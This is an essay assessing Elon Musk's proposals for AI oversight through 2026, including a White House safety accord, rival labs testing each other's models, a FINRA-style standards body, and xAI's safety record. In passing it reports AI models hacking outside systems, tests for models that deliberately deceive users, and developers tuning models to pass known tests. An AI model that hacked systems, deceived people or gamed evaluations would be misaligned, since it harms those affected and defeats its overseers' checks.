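Musk had expected public warnings to be powerful even without enforcement, but those of 2026 had little effect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Then the heads of three leading AI companies publicly called for a slowdown, and the president dismissed the idea within two days. An independent referee might be more persuasive than an executive with shares to sell,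 but Sunak was right to want more than warnings.

### Setting rules and stopping a release

Binding rules for the whole industry require a law, specialists to write the rules and inspectors to check compliance. Amodei wants Congress to pass such a law and has suggested modeling it on the FAA, as Musk did in 2017, with required technical testing for the most capable models. His November essay adds risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version of that limit internally and that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

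Until then, the accord is the closest thing the United States has to a common rule. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

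On December 3 the companies accepted a deadline of December 31 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and a deadline of January 31, 2027 to have minimum standards for those controls in place. They also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026).

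Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in the game above amounts to a fine of zero. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. The accord could still do some good, because executives would find it harder to say they didn't know about a problem if an auditor had found it and the board had received the report.

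The power to stop a release most directly answers step 4, but it is also the easiest to abuse. To use it, a referee needs legal authority, evidence it can gather quickly, and a procedure for lifting the ban. The June order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have created one without a law authorizing it, and that courts would have blocked him if he tried.

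On June 12, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The Center calls the action a "chaotic" ban on use by foreigners. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic could restore the models on July 1. Also in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reports that OpenAI did so under pressure and did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default. RANE thought such moves could slow American companies and help Chinese ones, which is the problem of the unregulated third developer.

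The government reversed Musk's sequence. The executive order had given agencies 60 days to work out how to test models for dangerous hacking abilities, but the Commerce Department acted after ten. Officials may have had good evidence about Fable 5, but outsiders had no published standard for judging the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" and noted that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both say that a voluntary program had become compulsory in practice.

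### Keeping a referee independent

Under the accord, the company being audited hires the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then give them a good report, or agree to look only where it will find nothing wrong. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality review. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has an interest in the rules, but her objection is sound. A stronger safeguard would be to have all the companies pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditors.

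Government appointments can also make a referee dependent on the president. The president appoints the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force that agreed on the December deadlines. Congress has traditionally protected regulators by giving them fixed terms and limiting the president's power to fire them, but the Trump administration has fought the limits on firing in court.

A referee also depends on the companies for information. The FAA, Musk's favorite example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Putting the referee's own staff inside the company helps, and Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent. But bank supervisors can grow too close to the banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review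 its supervision, and in 2009 he described a culture of deference to the banks. Rotating the evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, as would a legal right to see raw records instead of summaries.

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. This usually takes years, but a company was involved in the accord from the start. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to reports collected in Stan's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (2026). Anthropic wrote a safety bill of its own that circulated in Congress in October. Sacks objected that the bill's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁵ calculations in training, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech,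 Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. AEI, a free-market think tank, likewise fears that licensing would protect established companies from newcomers. A threshold that rises as frontier models use more computation would answer much of this objection, since small companies would stay below it.

Secrecy makes capture harder to detect, and the administration has been secretive about its testing framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help hackers learn and help developers pass it. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the criteria, the procedure and the reasons for each decision.

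A government could also use the power to block for political ends. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, warns that an administration that can cut off a company's revenue can extract concessions, perhaps at first for the public good and later to restrict speech. Amodei is, in Basu's words, a "MAGA bogeyman", so people were bound to suspect a grudge when the government pulled Anthropic's models, whether or not there was one.

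Court review is the obvious protection against a president who would block a model out of a grudge. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). But that standard would also require strong proof of a danger before it happened, which is very hard to get if Musk is right about AI. A court could instead let the government delay a release for a few weeks on weaker evidence, and require the stronger proof only for a longer block.

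## Musk's later proposals and his own record

### SB 1047

The most detailed AI bill Musk has publicly supported is California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the bill would have required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, protected whistleblowers, and let the state's attorney general sue.

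On August 26, 2024, Musk wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill, though he called it "a tough call" that would upset some people. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, just as governments regulate any technology that might endanger the public, though his public warnings had begun ten years earlier. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits likely outweighed its costs.

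Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, that smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require outside audits.

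SB 1047 partly matched step 5 of Musk's argument because it was proactive regulation and would have applied to every large developer doing business in California. But no official would have approved models in advance. Each developer would have judged its own model and been accountable to a court afterward.

### The peer-review proposal

By July 2026 Musk wanted the companies themselves to do most of the checking. He explained how in an interview with *The Economist*, published on July 23 and recorded three days earlier, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reports it, the plan had four steps:

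1. The leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security.
2. Before a company releases a new model, its competitors get a week or two to examine it.
3. A competitor that finds a problem flags it, and the developer is expected to fix it.
4. The government acts only if the developer is not addressing the problem.

Musk wanted this to start immediately. He said it was "quite difficult for someone in the government" to judge a release without deep technical understanding and without working at the frontier of AI.

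Musk is right that most officials couldn't do it, but a government can hire people who can, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute. In 2017 he wanted an agency like the FAA, whose engineers don't build airliners either. His plan also needs capable officials at step 4. If Google reported that a new xAI model helps people make a dangerous virus, and xAI replied that it had fixed the problem, a government official would have to decide which company was right, probably within days. Under Musk's plan, that official may never have seen the model before.

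Musk gave a fuller version on September 14 (some reports say the 15th), by video at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) lists the companies he wanted to include: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese ones. They would test, for example, whether a model helps people develop biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceives them. Musk said companies would no longer be grading their own homework, because they would have competitors "raising the alarm if they see concerns". In 2023 he had wanted an independent referee to raise such concerns.

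Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, published a transcript of an interview in which Musk proposed that AI companies test one another's models. Each company would open its API, the connection through which outside software sends a model questions and receives answers, and competitors would run their own tests through it. Musk compared this to proofreading, where writers miss their own mistakes. The interviewer asked whether companies would use the tests to steal from one another, and Musk answered that any theft would be visible in the logs. He also suggested making the testing tools open source. He said that more regulation might be necessary over time and that Congress might eventually create a regulator, but that the companies could start right away, without waiting for a meeting of the UN General Assembly.

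Musk's precedent was the film industry, which adopted its own ratings to keep the government from censoring movies. It's a good example of an industry regulating itself under threat, but the ratings come from a board of parents that the industry funds, not from rival studios. Film ratings are therefore a better precedent for a separate testing body than for competitors testing each other.

### Whether rivals would make good inspectors

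A government referee would struggle to hire people who can test models, because AI companies outbid it. Peer review would solve this problem because the companies already employ those people. The companies would also have a reason to test a competitor's model thoroughly, since they benefit if it has flaws.

A company about to launch its own model gains from every week that a rival spends answering complaints, whether or not the reported flaw is serious. Musk's plan limits the damage, since a complaint doesn't block a release by itself, but only by handing the dispute to the government. Publishing each company's record of false alarms would help.

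The opposite danger is that the companies go easy on each other. The same eight or nine firms would review one another repeatedly, so each might hold back criticism for fear of retaliation. Regular calls between competitors would also raise the antitrust problem for which Amodei wanted a waiver.

Copying is harder to prevent than Musk suggested. A company can train a model on a rival's answers, a technique called distillation. A crude attempt would show up in logs, but a thorough safety test also consists of thousands of difficult questions, so the two can look alike. Logs also can't stop engineers from learning how good a competitor's next model is, which is most useful to a company that is behind. In July 2026 Musk called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. His own company, xAI, would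 therefore have gained more from an early look at Anthropic's models than Anthropic would have gained from seeing xAI's chatbot, Grok.

Testing each other's models would also take the companies a lot of work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released models in the month before the *Economist* interview. At a week or two per model, each would have spent three to six weeks of testing time that month on the other three companies' models, not counting those from Meta or the Chinese companies.

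The Chinese companies are the hardest to include and perhaps the most important. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model that performed at the frontier and anyone could download and modify. Such a model has to be tested before release. But in June the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models because foreigners might use them, and it would probably not like Anthropic to give Chinese competitors access to its models even before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported that the two countries were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI agreement at their leaders' meeting the following week.

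Two further weaknesses are easier to fix. Musk worried that developers tune their models to pass known tests, but open-source tests are the easiest to tune for, so reviewers would have to keep some questions secret. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for peer review, but competitors could have caught it only if the rule also covered internal use.

The other companies rejected Musk's proposal that AI firms monitor each other, according to the headline of *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026), a German report that called the plan unlikely to happen. Many people in the industry wanted a neutral checker instead. After the AI employees' letter in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

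A small trial had already gone fairly well, though. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models through APIs, and they published the results that August. Each found faults, including that some OpenAI models would help with dangerous requests. But the companies had already released those models, so a bad result could not delay a launch. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety testing. So the companies can cooperate on testing despite distrusting each other, at least when little money depends on the result.

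### The Hassabis proposal and the stalled order

Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed a separate testing body on July 14, nine days before Musk's interview appeared. The industry would pay for this Frontier AI Standards Body and the federal government would oversee it. It would test models before release, voluntarily at first, and its reviews could later become binding rules. Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* says the tests would cover hacking, biological risks and deception, and that both Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft publicly endorsed the idea.

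Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. American brokerage firms pay for it, and it can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

A body like this has advantages over peer review. Its testers would not be selling a competing model, and the government would have someone to ask when a developer disputed a finding. Its main disadvantage is that it would take longer to set up, because it would need staff and legal authority, whereas two companies can swap API access in an afternoon. There's no reason not to do both, since companies could start testing each other's models immediately and hand the job over when the new body was ready.

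The Trump administration considered something similar. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* describes two options still under consideration, a body like FINRA and a voluntary scheme like film ratings. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that David Sacks opposed any new regulator, telling ministers at a G20 meeting that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

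### xAI's record

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023, before he signed the pause letter, which came out about two weeks later. According to Carrier Management (2023), the Musk Foundation was the biggest contributor to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter. On November 3, the day after Musk's conversation with Sunak about referees, Fortune's *Elon Musk’s AI startup is about to release its tech* (2023) reported that xAI's first product would be released soon.

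At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI joined other developers in promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft on time, but the draft applied only to models that were not yet in development. xAI gave itself three months to revise it, missed that deadline in May, and published a finished version in August. In July, it released Grok 4 without the safety report that competitors usually publish with a new model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI. The company published the report in August, about six weeks after the model's release.

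Fortune (2025) wrote that Grok had "fewer guardrails than some of its competitors", and Musk presented this as a commitment to truth. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. In January 2026 regulators in several countries opened investigations after people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children. These failures did not threaten civilization, but a careful company catches such failures before release. Musk was also proposing regular safety calls while xAI stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, the group most similar to them, where six other companies share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

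Musk's response to European rules was mixed. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the most severe risks. It refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, and called parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta did not sign any of the chapters. xAI's choice fits the exception Musk has always made for catastrophic danger.

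xAI has also gone to court against state laws. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law exposed trade secrets and violated free speech. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. Neither law is about extinction, so Musk can oppose both and still want a referee. The California suit is a little awkward for him, though, because a summary of training data is a modest form of the insight he has asked for since 2017.

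### Musk and the White House in 2026

The claims about Musk's lobbying are less certain than xAI's public record. When Trump canceled the signing of an AI executive order in May, the *Washington Post* reported that calls from Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg had persuaded him. Semafor gave a similar account, citing people familiar with the matter. Musk denied it. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) quotes him writing "I still don't know what was in that executive order" and saying that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. The dispute hasn't been settled publicly, so it would be unfair to treat the report as proven.

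Musk's public statements on regulation that September were mixed. On September 1 he told G20 ministers by video that new technology should be "default legal". That view is compatible with treating AI as the "rare case" he described in 2017. But he was speaking at a meeting where, Curi reports, the Americans were urging other countries to hold off on regulating AI.

On September 12, Musk responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by writing "Dario is right". Two days later, at the All-In Summit, he said he had perhaps said more than he should have. He had meant that AI was very dangerous and that safety had to improve. According to The Paper, a Shanghai news site, he was not endorsing Amodei's whole plan for slowing down and regulating AI. His clarification on X had received much less attention than the original post.

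On September 17, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had each raised concerns about the proposed oversight body with Trump, who backed away from it. According to Duprey's *Gang of 3* (2026), they argued that the body would cement the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) adds that they questioned how it would be set up and run. Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, notes that the *Journal* relied on several unnamed sources.

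If the report is accurate, in September Musk helped stop a version of the idea he had endorsed in July. He may have liked the idea but disliked the version that reached Trump. A company has good reason to fear a regulator that its three strongest competitors control, but the obvious remedy is to change who controls it. FINRA's board, for example, has more public members than industry members.

SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, was one of the six companies that signed the White House accord on September 29. Musk sat at Trump's left at the lunch that day, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord resembles Musk's July plan in that the companies meet regularly and the government stays in the background, but auditors hired by the companies do the checking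 instead of competitors. Signing was consistent with what Musk had proposed, and because the accord is voluntary, it required little of him.

### Self-interest and inconsistency

People have long suspected that AI executives call for regulation because it helps their businesses. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulators. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was giving its models away. Neither he nor Ng was talking mainly about Musk. Sacks later made the same charge against Anthropic, accusing it of "fear-mongering" in a post quoted by 404 Media.

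The version aimed at Musk is a bit different because he was usually behind his competitors. Das (2023), in *Halting AI*, attributed an ulterior motive to him within days of the pause letter. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while Musk's new company hired researchers and bought chips. By the same reasoning, he would later have wanted early access to Anthropic's models and no oversight body run by the leading companies.

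This theory fits much of what Musk did, but it fits his endorsement of SB 1047 poorly. Grok 3, which xAI released six months later, probably used enough computation to be covered by the bill. xAI would have faced the same audits and lawsuits as OpenAI, and compliance might have been harder for it because it was behind on safety paperwork. A cynic can answer that Musk was suing OpenAI the month he endorsed the bill and would have accepted some trouble for xAI to cause Altman more. That's possible, but a theory explains little if it counts both his support for regulation and his opposition to it as proof of selfishness.

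The charge of inconsistency is stronger. In May 2024, LeCun mocked Musk for recruiting engineers to build something that Musk said might kill everyone. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complained in 2026 that tech companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists "to do the very opposite". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Bores was referring to OpenAI, but his complaint would also apply to Musk if the *Journal*'s sources are right.

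Musk answers that AI is coming whether or not he builds it. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. In 2025 he said he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This applies step 4 of his argument to himself. A person can race and still sincerely want a referee to stop the race, just as a company in a prisoner's dilemma can prefer a rule that binds everyone. Taking part also gave him influence, including with the president.

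But that reply explains only why he builds AI. It does not explain xAI's late safety reports, which the company could have published on time without losing the race, or why he would oppose a referee. If he used his influence in September to stop one, taking part in the race made his original goal harder to reach.

Musk's later proposals and his own record don't show that his 2017 argument is wrong. Anyone can check, without trusting Musk, how long Congress took to regulate cars or whether companies in a race have an incentive to skimp on safety. To assess his more recent claim that officials can hardly judge a release, outsiders have to rely more on the word of people who run AI companies, who are the people those officials would inspect.
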